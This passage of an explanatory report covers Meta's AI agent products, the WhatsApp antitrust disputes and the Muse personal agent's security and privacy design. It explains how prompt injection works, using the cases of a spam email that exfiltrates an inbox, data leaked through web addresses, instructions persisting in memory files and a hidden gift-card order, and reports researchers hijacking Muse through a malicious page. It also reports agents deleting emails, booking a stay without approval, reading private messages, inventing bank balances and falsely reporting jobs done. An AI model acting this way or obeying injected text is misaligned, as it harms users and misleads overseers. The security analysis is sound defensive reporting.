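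Meta had already set up a smaller unit called Enterprise Solutions, which planned to build "repeatable playbooks and tooling" for its work with companies. PYMNTS's *Meta Is Coming for Enterprise AI* said that this is how companies talk when they want to turn a service into a product before they have tested it. Hiring the head of a listed software company suggests that Meta had since become more serious about the business. Selling to large companies usually takes sales staff, contracts and support, and Meta has less experience with these than with products that people set up themselves.

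| Product | Who uses it | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta Business Agent | Businesses with customers on Meta's apps | Answers questions, recommends products, books appointments and sells | General release in June 2026 |
| Meta AI business assistant | Advertisers | Advises on campaigns and helps with account problems | Released to all eligible advertisers by April 2026 |
| Ads AI connectors | Advertisers with another company's agent | Let that agent analyze and change campaigns | Open test from April 2026 |
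| Meta Enterprise Platform | Companies that want to buy AI | Sells Muse and other Meta AI tools | Announced in September 2026 |

### WhatsApp's rule on rival AI assistants

Meta welcomes other companies' agents into its advertising accounts, where they help customers spend money with Meta, but it has been much less open to them on WhatsApp, where they compete with Meta AI.

Until January 2026, people could chat on WhatsApp with assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, or smaller ones such as Luzia and Poke. Their developers used the same API that airlines and shops use to talk to customers. In October 2025, Meta announced that it would ban general-purpose AI assistants from this API starting 15 January 2026. A travel agency could still use another company's AI to answer questions about bookings, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT as a WhatsApp contact.

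Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December 2025, and the European Commission opened an investigation the same month. In Brazil, the makers of the assistants Luzia and Zapia complained to CADE, the country's competition authority, which issued a similar order in January. Meta appealed, arguing among other things that chatbots could overload its systems, but CADE's tribunal unanimously rejected the appeal. In March Meta let the assistants operate in Brazil but charged a fee for each message. In April CADE decided that the fee broke its order and upheld a fine of 250,000 reais a day until Meta complied. Meta replied that the order had never prohibited charging and that its fee was commercially reasonable.

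The fine seems too small to change Meta's mind. It would total about 91 million reais over a full year, a trivial amount for a company that earns more than $50 billion a quarter. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform*, updated on 15 October, still listed charges for assistants in Brazil.

The European Union can impose far larger penalties. On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp within five working days, on the terms that applied before October 2025. If Meta disobeys, it can be fined up to 10% of its annual turnover (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). This was only the second time the Commission had issued a temporary order under its current competition rules. The order will last until the Commission rules on whether Meta broke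 the law, or until June 2029 at the latest.

The Commission was mainly concerned about timing. Its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, argued that the market for AI assistants was growing so fast that rivals could be gone before an ordinary investigation ended. She also said Meta's fee was so high that it amounted to a ban (Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Meta said it had stopped charging the fee for AI assistants in the EU on 13 May, four weeks before the order. If so, the order mainly prevented Meta from reintroducing the fee.

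Meta called the decision "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It complained that OpenAI and other huge companies could now use for free a product that many European businesses pay for (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). This was only partly true in June. Businesses paid for templates such as marketing messages, but not for ordinary replies, the kind of message an assistant sends. The complaint became stronger in October, when Meta started charging businesses for those replies while European assistants still sent them for free. Meta created that difference itself, although it could not charge the assistants without breaking the order.

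The full decision came out in October. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that assistants didn't need WhatsApp and that technical pressure justified keeping them out. The first argument has some merit, since people can open ChatGPT in its own app. But a new company has to persuade people to install its app, while WhatsApp is already on their phones. The technical argument is hard to reconcile with Meta's willingness to let the assistants back in for a fee, unless the fee was meant to reduce traffic.

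Türkiye opened its own investigation on 5 June and gave Meta a month to stop putting rivals at a disadvantage, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye launches anti-trust probe into Meta*. Meta lists 15 October as the start of free access in Türkiye.

By then, assistants could use WhatsApp in 32 countries (the 30 in the European Economic Area, plus Brazil and Türkiye). The ban still applied everywhere else, because Meta's terms allow these assistants only where the law requires it. The restriction affects agents as well as chatbots, so someone who wants to add another company's personal agent as a WhatsApp contact may be able to do so in Lisbon but not in New York.

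### Agents that deal with each other

In April, Zuckerberg promised that personal and business agents would form an "ecosystem". In principle, a personal agent could already ask a shop's agent about a pair of boots in plain English, because both work with text.

Plain text is a poor way to make a purchase, though. The shop can't tell whether the buyer is a person or a program, or whether the program is allowed to spend its owner's money. "I'll take the black ones" might be an order or a preference. To trade reliably, agents need a protocol, meaning an agreed format for stating who they act for, what they may spend, what they are offering and when a deal is final.

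Agent2Agent, an open protocol that Google introduced in 2025, covers part of this. Each agent publishes a machine-readable description of what it can do. Another agent can then send it a task, answer its questions and follow its progress. A shop's agent could use this to accept a request for boots from another company's agent. The protocol alone does not determine whether the buyer's agent may pay.

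Meta's guide to its business platform, last updated in July, does not mention this protocol or a similar one. It describes how the agent talks to customers, uses the shop's software and hands over to staff, but includes no separate channel for a customer's agent. This fits Li's warning in April that such dealings were further off.

Meta's pricing could also cause trouble once personal agents start bargaining with business agents. A personal agent wouldn't tire of haggling as a person does, and could ask for a better price 30 times in a row. The shop would pay 4 to 5 cents for each of its agent's replies, or $1.20 to $1.50 in total, even if the buyer bought nothing. With thousands of personal agents comparing prices at every shop, businesses would need a way to limit how long their own agents keep answering.

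## The Muse agent released in September 2026 and how it works

On 8 September 2026, Meta released the Muse agent in the United States for people aged 18 and over, according to ABC News' *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026). They could use it in iPhone and Android apps, on the web, or as a contact in WhatsApp, and Meta said it would soon bring the agent to its glasses. By October the agent was available in four countries, and India had a waiting list, according to Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped*.

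Using the agent is like texting a person. Users can name it, give it an avatar and choose how it writes. At launch it ran on Muse Spark 1.3, according to eesel's *What is Meta Muse?* (2026). Meta followed that model in October with a stronger one for agents, which Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) describes as better at keeping track of what matters to a person.

In the title of *Introducing Muse*, Meta calls the product the world's first personal AI agent "built for everyone". OpenClaw, another personal AI agent, had come out ten months earlier, so Meta's claim to be first depends on the words "built for everyone". In September, Muse was available only to adults in one country.

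### What the agent can do

Meta's examples include sending an email, booking travel, getting a better price for a used car, lowering a bill, and adjusting a training plan when other parts of someone's life change. The training plan example is very close to what Zuckerberg described to investors in April.

Much of this depends on connectors, which let the agent send requests to other services in a fixed format. To record a dentist's appointment, for example, it sends the calendar a date, a time and a title. In a browser, it would have to find the right button, fill in the right boxes and notice if the page had changed. SiliconANGLE reported that the agent needs access to email, calendars, finances, health and fitness data and smart home devices. Forkast also lists shopping, dining, music and events.

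According to *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, an engineering post by a vice-president at MSL (Sheasha, 2026), Meta worked with each service on its connector and wrote a skill with instructions for using it. The agent can also write its own connector for a service that has an API, and it uses the browser for everything else.

In *I asked Meta's Muse for its filesystem*, the developer James (2026) describes asking his agent to archive all the files it could see and send them to his Google Drive, which it did. The files totalled 6.8 GB and included about 68 folders of skills, for services such as Outlook, Google Workspace and Meta's own apps. Slack, Dropbox and Canva also appeared in two settings files, which James took as a hint that connectors for them were coming. He also found tools for making spreadsheets and presentations, a system for building small web apps, and 113 records of work by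 sub-agents.

In November, Meta let paying subscribers in the US have the agent phone businesses, for example to book a table or ask customer service a question (Keverenge, 2026, *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*). Drawing on a TechCrunch report, Owen (2026) writes in *What Muse's paid-only AI phone calls mean for you* that many businesses hang up on AI callers. The feature may therefore disappoint some subscribers.

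### Memory and unprompted suggestions

In one of Meta's examples, someone saves a recipe video on Instagram and the agent writes a shopping list from it. The agent can also propose a dinner party menu and check what each friend can't eat before inviting them. This requires it to retain facts from one conversation and use them in another.

James found that the agent stores its memory in plain text files, much as OpenClaw does. One file, which has the same name as OpenClaw's, MEMORY.md, is a short list of facts, preferences and commitments, while dated files hold the day-to-day record. If a user mentions in October that a friend can't eat nuts, the agent can write this down and read it before planning a dinner in December. Keeping the main file short reduces computation.

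Users can tell the agent to forget something. Deleting a line from the main file is easy, but the same fact may also appear in several dated files, so the agent would have to search those too.

The agent has to run without being prompted if it is to make unsolicited suggestions. Sheasha mentions that each user's virtual computer can handle "crons", which are scheduled jobs. OpenClaw's half-hourly timer works the same way. A scheduled run might compare a new email with the calendar and find that the user's passport expires before a trip she has booked. The difficulty is deciding which suggestions to send, since a person who gets five trivial ones a day will probably start ignoring them.

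### What the plans cost

| Plan | Monthly price | Weekly limit | Phone calls to US businesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Enough for "most of what people need", according to Meta | No |
| Power | $20 | 500 million tokens | Since November |
| Maximum | $100 | 3 billion tokens | Since November |

The paid limits Owen reports are generous. A 20-step job like the hotel booking uses about 450,000 tokens, most of them stored text that the model reads again. If Meta counts all of these, the $20 plan covers about 1,100 such jobs a week. At the prices Meta charged developers in July, that many jobs would cost about $170 a week, or $740 a month. Meta's own costs are presumably lower, and few people will run that many jobs, but a heavy user could easily cost Meta more than the $20 they pay.

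Wang told Axios that the free plan should be enough for "the vast majority of users" and that subscriptions helped to cover the computing costs of the rest. In his keynote at Connect, Meta's annual conference, Zuckerberg said the company hoped to pay for the free plan by "taking a small fee from transactions", from which he expected it to profit over time (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Muse's mission*). This was one of the options Li had asked investors to imagine in April.

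Reece, a software developer, welcomed the change because he thinks advertising corrupts the products that depend on it. A transaction fee removes the reason to keep people scrolling, but it gives Meta a reason to favor sellers who pay the fee and to encourage people to buy.

### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Ten months before the release, Meta published a security rule for agents like this one. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls prompt injection a "fundamental, unsolved weakness" of all language models. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse it, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties in a single session:

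- **A:** It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

A new session starts with an empty context window. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not work autonomously. It needs supervision, through a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

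The reasoning is that the worst attacks need all three. In Meta's example, a spam email instructs an agent to collect the private contents of the user's inbox and send them to the attacker. The attacker needs A to get the instruction in, B to have something to steal and C to get it out. Removing any one of them stops the attack, but it would also remove a large part of what the Muse agent is for:

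| Property removed | How an email agent could work without it | What the Muse agent would lose |
|---|---|---|
| A | It reads mail only from trusted senders | Mail from strangers and most of the web |
| B | It runs in a test environment with no private data | The user's inbox, calendar and memory files |
| C | It writes only to trusted people, or a person checks each draft | The ability to send, book and buy by itself |

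The Muse agent can meet all three conditions within one small task. If a plumber emails to propose a time, the agent reads a stranger's message (A), checks the user's calendar (B) and replies (C). It therefore needs supervision under Meta's rule.

Even looking something up on the web can count as C, because a web address can contain data. A hijacked agent could request a page from an attacker's server using an address that includes the text of a private email, and the server would record it. Meta's example travel assistant guards against this by refusing to visit addresses it has put together itself.

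Memory causes another problem, because the rule applies to one session at a time. Suppose an agent reads a malicious web page in a session with no private data, and writes the page's hidden instruction into its memory file. The next session may have access to the inbox, and the instruction will still be in the memory file. Clearing the context window doesn't help if the agent then reloads that file.

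Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent an agent's ordinary mistakes, and that a user may approve a request without reading it. Summer Yue's agent deleted her emails with no attacker involved.

### A separate computer for each user

Sheasha writes that since early 2026 Meta's staff had given the agent access to their inboxes, calendars and a command line and let it run unattended, "which didn't always work out as planned". Meta therefore designed the system assuming that the agent might be under attack. The assumption was realistic, given how often attacks on Muse Spark had succeeded in the April tests.

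OpenClaw usually runs on the user's own computer, where her files are. Meta instead gives each user a virtual machine, which is a computer simulated in software. One physical server can hold many of them. Each virtual machine has its own Linux operating system, browser and storage, and holds the user's data and the passwords for services she has connected. Meta says one user's agent cannot reach another user's virtual machine. The language model runs elsewhere, so some of the user's data has to leave the virtual machine each time the model runs.

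Meta divides this machine, the Muse Secure VM, into two parts. A closed-off area called the runtime cell holds the agent's program, its tools and the user's working files, while security programs and the most sensitive data are kept outside it. On a Linux computer, the "root" account can normally do anything, but root inside the cell has only an ordinary user's powers outside it. The machine also blocks some requests from programs in the cell to the operating system.

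This kind of cell shares the core of the operating system with the rest of the machine. A serious flaw in that core could let a hijacked agent escape, which is probably one reason Meta blocks so many requests. The design also doesn't protect the apps on the user's own devices. In September a researcher found a flaw in the Mac app that let malware take over the agent, and Meta fixed it within a day, according to *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026).

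Outside the cell, separate models and classifiers check the text going to and from the language model for prompt injection and other threats. An attack that hijacks the agent doesn't switch them off, because the agent doesn't control that part of the machine.

Passwords also stay outside the cell. Mathrubhumi reports that the agent works with "surrogate tokens", which stand in for the real passwords and payment details. In a typical system of this kind, the agent asks to sign in with a placeholder such as "airline password", and a program outside the cell replaces it with the real password. According to Meta, this also works for passwords that the user types into the agent's browser.

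A web page cannot trick the agent into revealing a password it has never seen, but the page could still trick it into misusing an account it has signed in to. Something therefore also has to check what the agent does with the account.

### Sentinel and permissions

Sentinel does this checking. It runs on the same virtual machine as the agent but outside the cell, and nothing the agent does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel allows it, blocks it or asks the user.

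The user's permissions help determine which of these happens. She can let the agent read her email without letting it send any, and she can limit a permission to one task, service, transaction or period of time. Suppose she lets the agent read all her mail and reply to her son's school until Friday, but forbids it to send anything from her work account. Sentinel should then treat three emails differently:

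- **Allow:** a reply to the school on Thursday.
- **Ask:** a message to a plumber from her personal account.
- **Block:** any message from her work account.

This is much better protection than the chat instruction Yue relied on in February. Sentinel enforces permissions outside the conversation, so compaction can't remove them and a hijacked model can't rewrite them. If Yue had given her agent read-only access through a system like this, it could not have deleted her emails.

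The Muse agent asks before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or buying something, and carries on with less risky tasks that the user has already authorized. It doesn't ask about everything because, Meta executives told Axios, people who have to approve every small action may start approving requests by reflex. Deciding which tasks are risky is hard, as the unapproved forum post at Meta showed in March.

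For purchases and most emails, the user's approval satisfies the Rule of Two. For everything the agent does without asking, Sentinel itself has to be the "reliable means of validation", so it matters how Sentinel makes decisions. A clever email might sway a language model, but it will not change how an ordinary program enforces a rule such as "no payments above $50". Meta's launch post calls Sentinel an "agent", which suggests that a model makes at least some of its decisions. In 2025 Meta still preferred ordinary software and human approval for this job, and said it would continue to research supervision by other agents.

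Sentinel also can't make up for the agent's poor judgment. If the agent has permission to book a hotel and picks the wrong weekend, the booking is still permitted, and only the user is likely to notice.

Meta provides an audit trail that lists everything the agent has done and plans to do. Kate Crawford had called for such a record in March, after the deletion of Yue's emails. The list of plans is especially useful because the user can cancel a step before it happens. The record of past actions is most reliable if it comes from the programs that carry out those actions, because a model's own account may list a job as finished when it isn't, as Apollo found with Muse Spark.

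### A purchase from request to delivery

In an invented example that follows the rules Meta and Sheasha describe, a mother asks her agent on Monday to buy her son Leo a raincoat for under $60, to arrive by Friday. She had mentioned his size two weeks earlier.

| Step | What the agent sees | What Sentinel does | What the user does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Her message, and Leo's size in its memory | Nothing until the agent tries to reach the internet | Writes the message |
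| Search | The text and pictures on several shops' pages | Checks each outgoing request and allows ordinary browsing | Nothing |
| Sign-in | The shop's login page, but not her password | Checks that the agent may use this account | Nothing, if she stored the password earlier |
| Checkout | A basket with one coat, the delivery date and a total of $54 | Stops the purchase and asks her | Checks the details and approves |
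| Payment | The shop's confirmation, but not her real card number | Lets the approved purchase through | Nothing |
| Delivery | Emails from the shop and the delivery company | Allows the agent to read them under her email permission | Receives the coat, or asks for a return |

The payment goes through Link, a digital wallet from the payments company Stripe. Link stores the mother's real card details and generates a card number that works only once. The shop charges $54 to that number, and the money comes from her usual account. If criminals later steal the shop's customer records, the card number in them will no longer work.

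However, a one-time card does not prevent a bad purchase. Suppose one of the shops' pages contains hidden text instructing the agent to add a $200 gift card and send the code to a stranger. The classifiers might catch this. If they miss it and the agent obeys, the total at checkout becomes $254, and the mother has a good chance of noticing. If she taps "approve" without looking, Link will pay for both the coat and the gift card.

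The approval also has to cover one transaction at one price, rather than give the agent general permission to buy children's clothes. If the shop adds $12 for fast delivery after she has agreed to $54, the agent should have to ask again, because the new total of $66 is above her limit.

After a sale, Link's purchase protections cover lost or damaged items and price drops, and they include free returns on eligible purchases. Meta says the Muse agent is the first AI agent they cover. The protections would help if the coat arrived torn or didn't fit, but they would probably be less help with a gift card that somebody had already spent.

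### Is it easier than OpenClaw?

To use the Muse agent, people install an app, sign in and start typing. Meta supplies the model and the computer, whereas setting up OpenClaw requires a terminal, an API key from a model company and a computer that stays on. After testing Muse for a few days, Bell (2026) wrote in *How to get started with Meta's new AI agent, Muse* that there was "very little learning curve". Reece quotes the technology writer John Gruber, who praised the agent for giving each user a computer in the cloud and for being easy to install and use.

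The ease comes more from the packaging than from new technology. Mete Polat, a product designer who has worked at Netflix and Peloton, finds "nothing fundamentally novel" in the agent. Polat argues in *What Meta Got Right With Muse* (2026) that the main parts had existed for over a year in OpenClaw and other agents, and that Meta put them together in the right way. Reece points out that OpenAI had already been giving ChatGPT users a cloud computer of the same size for months, called ChatGPT Work, though hardly anyone knew. OpenAI released its own always-on agents, called dots, about three weeks after the Muse agent.

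Polat seems to judge the functions fairly but gives Meta too little credit for security. A beginner who accepts the default settings is much better protected with the Muse agent than with OpenClaw.

OpenClaw's users still have more control, because they can choose the model, read all of the program's code and keep their files at home. The Muse agent can reach a user's own devices, but only if the user connects them to Meta's cloud. It has a built-in connection to Tailscale, which links a person's computers into a private network.

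Users still have to decide how much the agent may do with their email and bank accounts. This is difficult, and beginners may not do it well.

### How well it does the tasks

Reviews provide much stronger evidence that the agent is pleasant to use than that it is reliable. Lenny's Newsletter, which is popular with product managers, tried it on calendar management, personal goals, a morning newsletter for the family and shopping in the browser. According to ClawBeat's *Muse review* (2026), the headline was that the agent "gets consumer UX right", referring to user experience. ClawBeat's summary describes the tests as successful but doesn't include the number of failed attempts.

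Not every test went smoothly. The Information ran another first-person account under the headline *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414*. The word "almost" suggests that someone or something stopped the loss in time, which is how the system should work, but a near loss is still not the experience Zuckerberg wanted for his mother.

These reviews are by writers and designers who are comfortable with new software and used the agent on a handful of tasks, so we can't tell from them how often it would succeed for beginners.

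Muse Spark 1.3 fully completed 32% of the computer tasks in OSWorld 2.0, which is the closest figure to a success rate for the agent. The agent should do better than this with email and calendars, where it uses connectors instead of working through a screen. Buying a raincoat from an unfamiliar website is much closer to what OSWorld tests.

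## Privacy and security of the Muse agent

A Muse agent can cost its user money by booking the wrong hotel, and if it has access to her email, calendar and bank account, it could also expose them to a thief or to Meta.

### Can Meta look inside?

Sheasha writes that the user's virtual machine, which is in Meta's cloud, sends out only limited data, to run the language model and to give Meta technical reports on how the software is working. SiliconANGLE said Meta was trying to convince people that it wouldn't snoop. David Singleton, who leads engineering for MSL's consumer products, said at the launch that company policy bars staff from accessing users' data, but that access would still be technically possible.

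Most cloud providers can read the data they store because they hold the keys to it. The Muse agent differs mainly in how much data it brings together, since one virtual machine may hold a person's mail, health data, purchases and passwords. A policy can also fail without Meta intending it, because an employee can break it or a court can order Meta to hand over anything it can read.

At the launch, Meta promised a stronger version, Muse Confidential VM, for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's conversations, with a key that only the user holds. Meta is developing it with Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encrypted messaging app Signal.

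Ordinary encryption leaves a gap. A server can store scrambled data, but it has to unscramble the data to work on it, and whoever runs the server can then read it from memory. Confidential VM would close this gap with a trusted execution environment, a feature of some processors that keeps a program's memory encrypted even from the owner of the machine. Such systems typically work like this:

1. The server starts the virtual machine, and the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
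2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a key that its manufacturer built into the chip.
3. The user's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a public log of approved versions.
4. If they match, the phone sends its key into the protected memory and the machine unlocks her data. If they don't, the phone keeps the key.

If Meta secretly added a program that copied every email, the software's fingerprint would change. The phone would then withhold the key unless Meta had also entered the altered version in the public log, where outsiders could find it. Meta plans to publish the log and the finished software, and to let selected security firms examine the source code.

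This would be an improvement, because outsiders could check a promise that users now have to trust. Users would still depend on the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways around this kind of protection. The language model also runs on other machines, and Meta could read the text there unless those machines had the same protection. Encryption also wouldn't protect the data if an attacker hijacked the agent, because the agent has to read the data to do its job.

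Axios reported in September that Meta aimed to release Confidential VM before the end of the year. Meta does not appear to have released it by early December. Gear Live (2026) advised people who had deliberately kept their inbox and calendar away from Meta that nothing in the launch was a reason to start sharing them. That advice still seems right for anyone whose main worry is Meta itself.

### Other apps and other people

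Meta also promised that people would choose which apps the agent connects to and how much access it gets. In November, *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026) found cases where the agent could access more than its users expected. The investigation drew on more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described things the agent had done against their wishes since its release. One employee wrote that the agent on her personal phone had reminded her to answer her sister's Signal message, although she had not given it access to other apps.

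A colleague had traced this to the agent's default permission to read notifications on Android phones. Signal encrypts messages between phones, but the receiving phone displays the text in a notification, which any program with this permission can read.

Reuters repeated the test with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society. The agent read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. The same requests failed on an iPhone, according to *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026).

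Meta's spokesman, Daniel Roberts, replied that the agent can reach other apps only through permissions that people explicitly grant. This may be accurate but still mislead people. Someone who allows the agent to read notifications might be thinking of parcel deliveries, but the permission also covers her messages. If she has never connected Signal, she will reasonably assume that the agent can't read her messages there. Meta could fix much of this by asking permission for each app's notifications separately and excluding private messages by default.

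In the week of Paul's report, Apple changed its operating system to give people more control over what agents can use. A columnist for Inc. magazine had accused the Muse agent of reading private chats in the Messages app on his Mac.

The employee's sister had never agreed to anything. When the agent came out, Paul had written that connecting it to real accounts raised the stakes for other people as well as for its users. Krištopaitytė (2026), in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, raised a related concern about the agent's memory, which can build up information on a user's friends, family and contacts. Remembering that a friend can't eat nuts helps when planning a dinner, but it also means that a fact about his health that he told one person is now on a computer that Meta runs. He can't see the record or tell the agent to forget it, because only the account holder has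 those controls.

Email services store messages from people who never signed up with them. An agent also picks out facts about those people and keeps them for later use. Meta could reduce this privacy problem by having the agent delete those facts after the event it needed them for, such as a dinner, unless the user asks it to keep them.

Columbus found that companies' security teams had no central way to see what the agent could access. If an employee connects her work email to her own Muse agent, her employer may not know that a copy of its correspondence is now in Meta's cloud.

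### Training and advertising

Meta can train its models on what people ask the agent unless they opt out. Meta said at the launch that its advertising systems don't receive users' conversations with the agent or the data on their virtual machines.

These two policies are compatible. If someone asks the agent to find a divorce lawyer, Meta may train a model on the conversation, but its ad systems should not receive information about it. The weakness is that Meta can train on conversations by default, and most people never change their settings. Meta gives software developers a large discount for letting it use their data in a similar way, while users of the free agent get nothing in return for their data unless they find the setting to opt out of sharing it.

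In October, Meta said that users could link the agent to Meta's apps to personalize the content and ads they see there. This is harder to reconcile with the September promise, which included no exception. Both statements can be true if the link stays off until the user turns it on and Meta explains clearly what information it shares. Even then, the agent could send Instagram a note that its user is training for a marathon, and Meta could still say that it had not shared her conversations. A clearer promise would also cover anything the agent infers from those conversations.

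Meta can also learn about purchases from the shops themselves. Many online shops report their sales to Meta so that it can measure whether its ads work. If the agent buys a raincoat from one of these shops, the shop may report the sale like any other. Keeping the virtual machine separate from the ad systems doesn't prevent this.

In most regions, Meta uses what people say to Meta AI to help choose their ads, but what they say to the Muse agent should not affect the ads they see. Both assistants are available in WhatsApp, so people could easily confuse them.

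### Security flaws before and after the release

Meta has been fairly open about the agent's weaknesses. Its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* describes the April model, like many of its competitors, as susceptible to prompt injection when it works as an agent. Sheasha writes that the finished agent "can and will still make mistakes", though Meta expects the protections around it to make them rarer and less harmful.

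Meta also has a bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find flaws. Meta ran it privately before the launch and opened it to everyone on 8 September. The top reward is $300,000, and a successful prompt injection that affects one user can earn up to $130,000. Rewards this large give researchers a good reason to report a flaw instead of selling it.

Meta's own engineers found several serious vulnerabilities in the weeks before the Muse agent's launch. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that at least one could have let an ordinary user get out of the virtual machine and reach sensitive databases inside Meta. Such a flaw is worse than one that exposes a single account, because it could put everyone's data at risk. The matter reached Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends to fix the problems.

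Three Meta executives wrote in an internal post that this work began on 27 August, 12 days before the release, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends", so some of it probably continued after people had begun using the agent. An anonymous source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid a delay, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable.

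The evidence for the repairs is good because Koebler saw internal posts and security documents. The prediction of a breach comes from one person, and Koebler notes that a late push on security isn't unusual before a major launch. Meta could have reduced the risk by starting with a few thousand users while the teams finished. Instead, it released the agent across the United States and promoted it heavily.

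Outside researchers found more flaws after the release. One in the Mac app, which Meta fixed within a day, became public on 21 September. Reuters' *Meta Bolsters Muse Safety Warning After Security Vulnerability Found* (2026), citing The Information, described another that could have let an attacker into a user's virtual machine. A researcher reported it through the bug bounty program. Reuters also reported that Meta initially rated the flaw SEV-2, its third-highest severity level, and decided to add a clearer safety warning to the product. A warning gives users little help in recognizing an attack.

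On 20 November, the security firm NebuSec reported that it had used a single malicious web page to take over the agent and read private chats, according to The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026). KIberblick's *Meta Muse* (2026) reports that the chats and memories left the virtual machine without any request for approval, and that the researchers eventually reached the store that holds the user's logins. Meta had designed the virtual machine to protect this data if an attacker hijacked the agent.

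NebuSec said that no real users were affected and that Meta had closed the gaps before publication. Meta had not publicly confirmed this when KIberblick wrote about it two days later. All three cases appear to be demonstrations by researchers rather than known thefts, though a criminal who found a flaw would have no reason to publish it. Three serious findings in under eleven weeks are still a lot for a product that Meta presents as secure from the ground up.

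### Bank balances from nowhere

Some of the employees' posts that Paul reviewed describe failures that involved no attacker. The agent wrote to staff about childcare they had not asked for and orders they had not placed. One man's agent usually sent him tide and weather information for fishing. In November it also sent the balances of two bank accounts, to the cent, although he had never discussed banking with it. He feared the data was somebody else's.

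Roberts called the cases "isolated incidents". He said that many of the apparent mix-ups were hallucinations, or information the model had made up, and that Meta had already dealt with them. Constantin reports that a member of MSL had explained the problem more fully to colleagues in early November, saying that built-in prompts push the agent to contact users between conversations and that it seemed to invent messages in response, often about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security.

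This explanation is plausible because a language model that has to reply when it has nothing to report may well make something up, and an invented amount can be as specific as $2,722.58. Separate virtual machines also make it less likely that one user's files would reach another user. But the language model runs outside those machines and serves many people, so a fault there could still send a reply to the wrong person. Reuters could not establish whether the messages were invented or sent to the wrong person, and Roberts described only "many" of them as hallucinations.

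Meta should be able to check whether the two balances appeared anywhere in the text the model was given. If they didn't, the model invented them. Publishing the results for all the suspected mix-ups would be much more convincing than a general assurance, especially if an outside auditor did the checks.

Even invented balances can do harm, because a user might move money in response to one or stop believing the agent's real warnings. The explanation also points to a conflict in the design, since prompts that bring people back to the app may help Meta keep users while producing messages that nobody needs. The explanation doesn't cover the Signal case, because the agent had read a real message.

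### When approval becomes a reflex

The Muse agent asks its user for approval before sensitive actions, but this protects her only if she reads the requests. Nearly all of them will be harmless, so she learns to tap "approve" without looking. For example, if she gets 40 requests a day and one in 1,000 would do damage, she sees a harmful one about every 25 days, after approving about 1,000 harmless ones.

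A simple example with invented numbers shows why asking less often can be safer. If the agent asks about all 40 actions, she might properly read 20% of the requests and so catch 20% of the harmful ones. If it asks only about the three riskiest, she might read 90% of those requests. Provided that these three include 80% of the harmful actions, she catches:

0.8 × 0.9 = 72%

But this depends on the agent's software choosing the right three requests. If those three included less than about 22% of the harmful actions (0.2 ÷ 0.9), she would have been better off with all 40.

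For the same reason, Meta has the agent ask for approval only for sensitive actions. Singleton said that these requests also go to the user without passing through the language model. Otherwise, a hijacked model could describe an email containing the user's bank statements as a reply to a friend.

The approach is sensible, but its success depends on which actions Meta decides require the user's permission. Constantin reports that one employee's agent booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Meta says the agent checks with its user before a purchase, so if the employee's account is right, either an earlier permission was too broad or the check failed. Asking less often would not have prevented the booking.

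Users also approve permissions when they set up the agent, and they may give these approvals the least thought of all. A new user grants several in a row to start using the product, before she has seen what it does with them. The Signal case shows how much a single permission can cover. The agent could wait to ask for notification access until a task first needs it, and explain what it will be able to read. It could also remind users every few months of permissions they no longer use.

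### Meta's record and the law

People can judge Meta's promises partly by whether it has kept earlier ones. In 2019 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, imposed a $5 billion penalty on the company, then called Facebook, for deceiving users about their control over their personal information. Sedai, a software company, cites the penalty on its blog as a reason to doubt any promise by Meta not to keep data.

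The FTC's investigation followed the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consulting firm obtained data on up to 87 million Facebook users. Most of them had never installed the quiz app that collected the data, but had friends who did. Meta still faced legal consequences from the scandal in October 2026, when it planned to appeal an order in New Mexico. The scandal is a close precedent for the Muse agent, because one person's permission again exposes information about people who never signed up.

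An old scandal doesn't show that Meta is breaking its promises now, and the FTC's order gives users some protection. The order forbids Meta to misrepresent how it handles personal information and requires it to review the privacy risks of new products before releasing them. If Meta broke its specific promise about ads by secretly using the agent's conversations to choose them, it would therefore risk another large penalty. Vaguer assurances, such as calling the agent private and secure, would be harder to enforce.

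Meta runs both the agent and Sentinel, the program that checks it. Separating the two on the virtual machine helps against an attacker who has hijacked the agent, but it doesn't protect the user from Meta, which writes the rules for both and can change them in an update. Confidential VM would make such a change visible, but someone independent of Meta would still have to notice it and understand what it did.

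According to Paul, Zuckerberg has cited the agent's protections in rejecting calls for industry-wide safety standards. He argues that companies already have an incentive to build safe products because they want to keep customers' trust and avoid legal risk. Meta's terms weaken the legal incentive by holding users responsible for what the agent does. And if the agent leaks data silently, customers often won't know they have a reason to stop trusting it.

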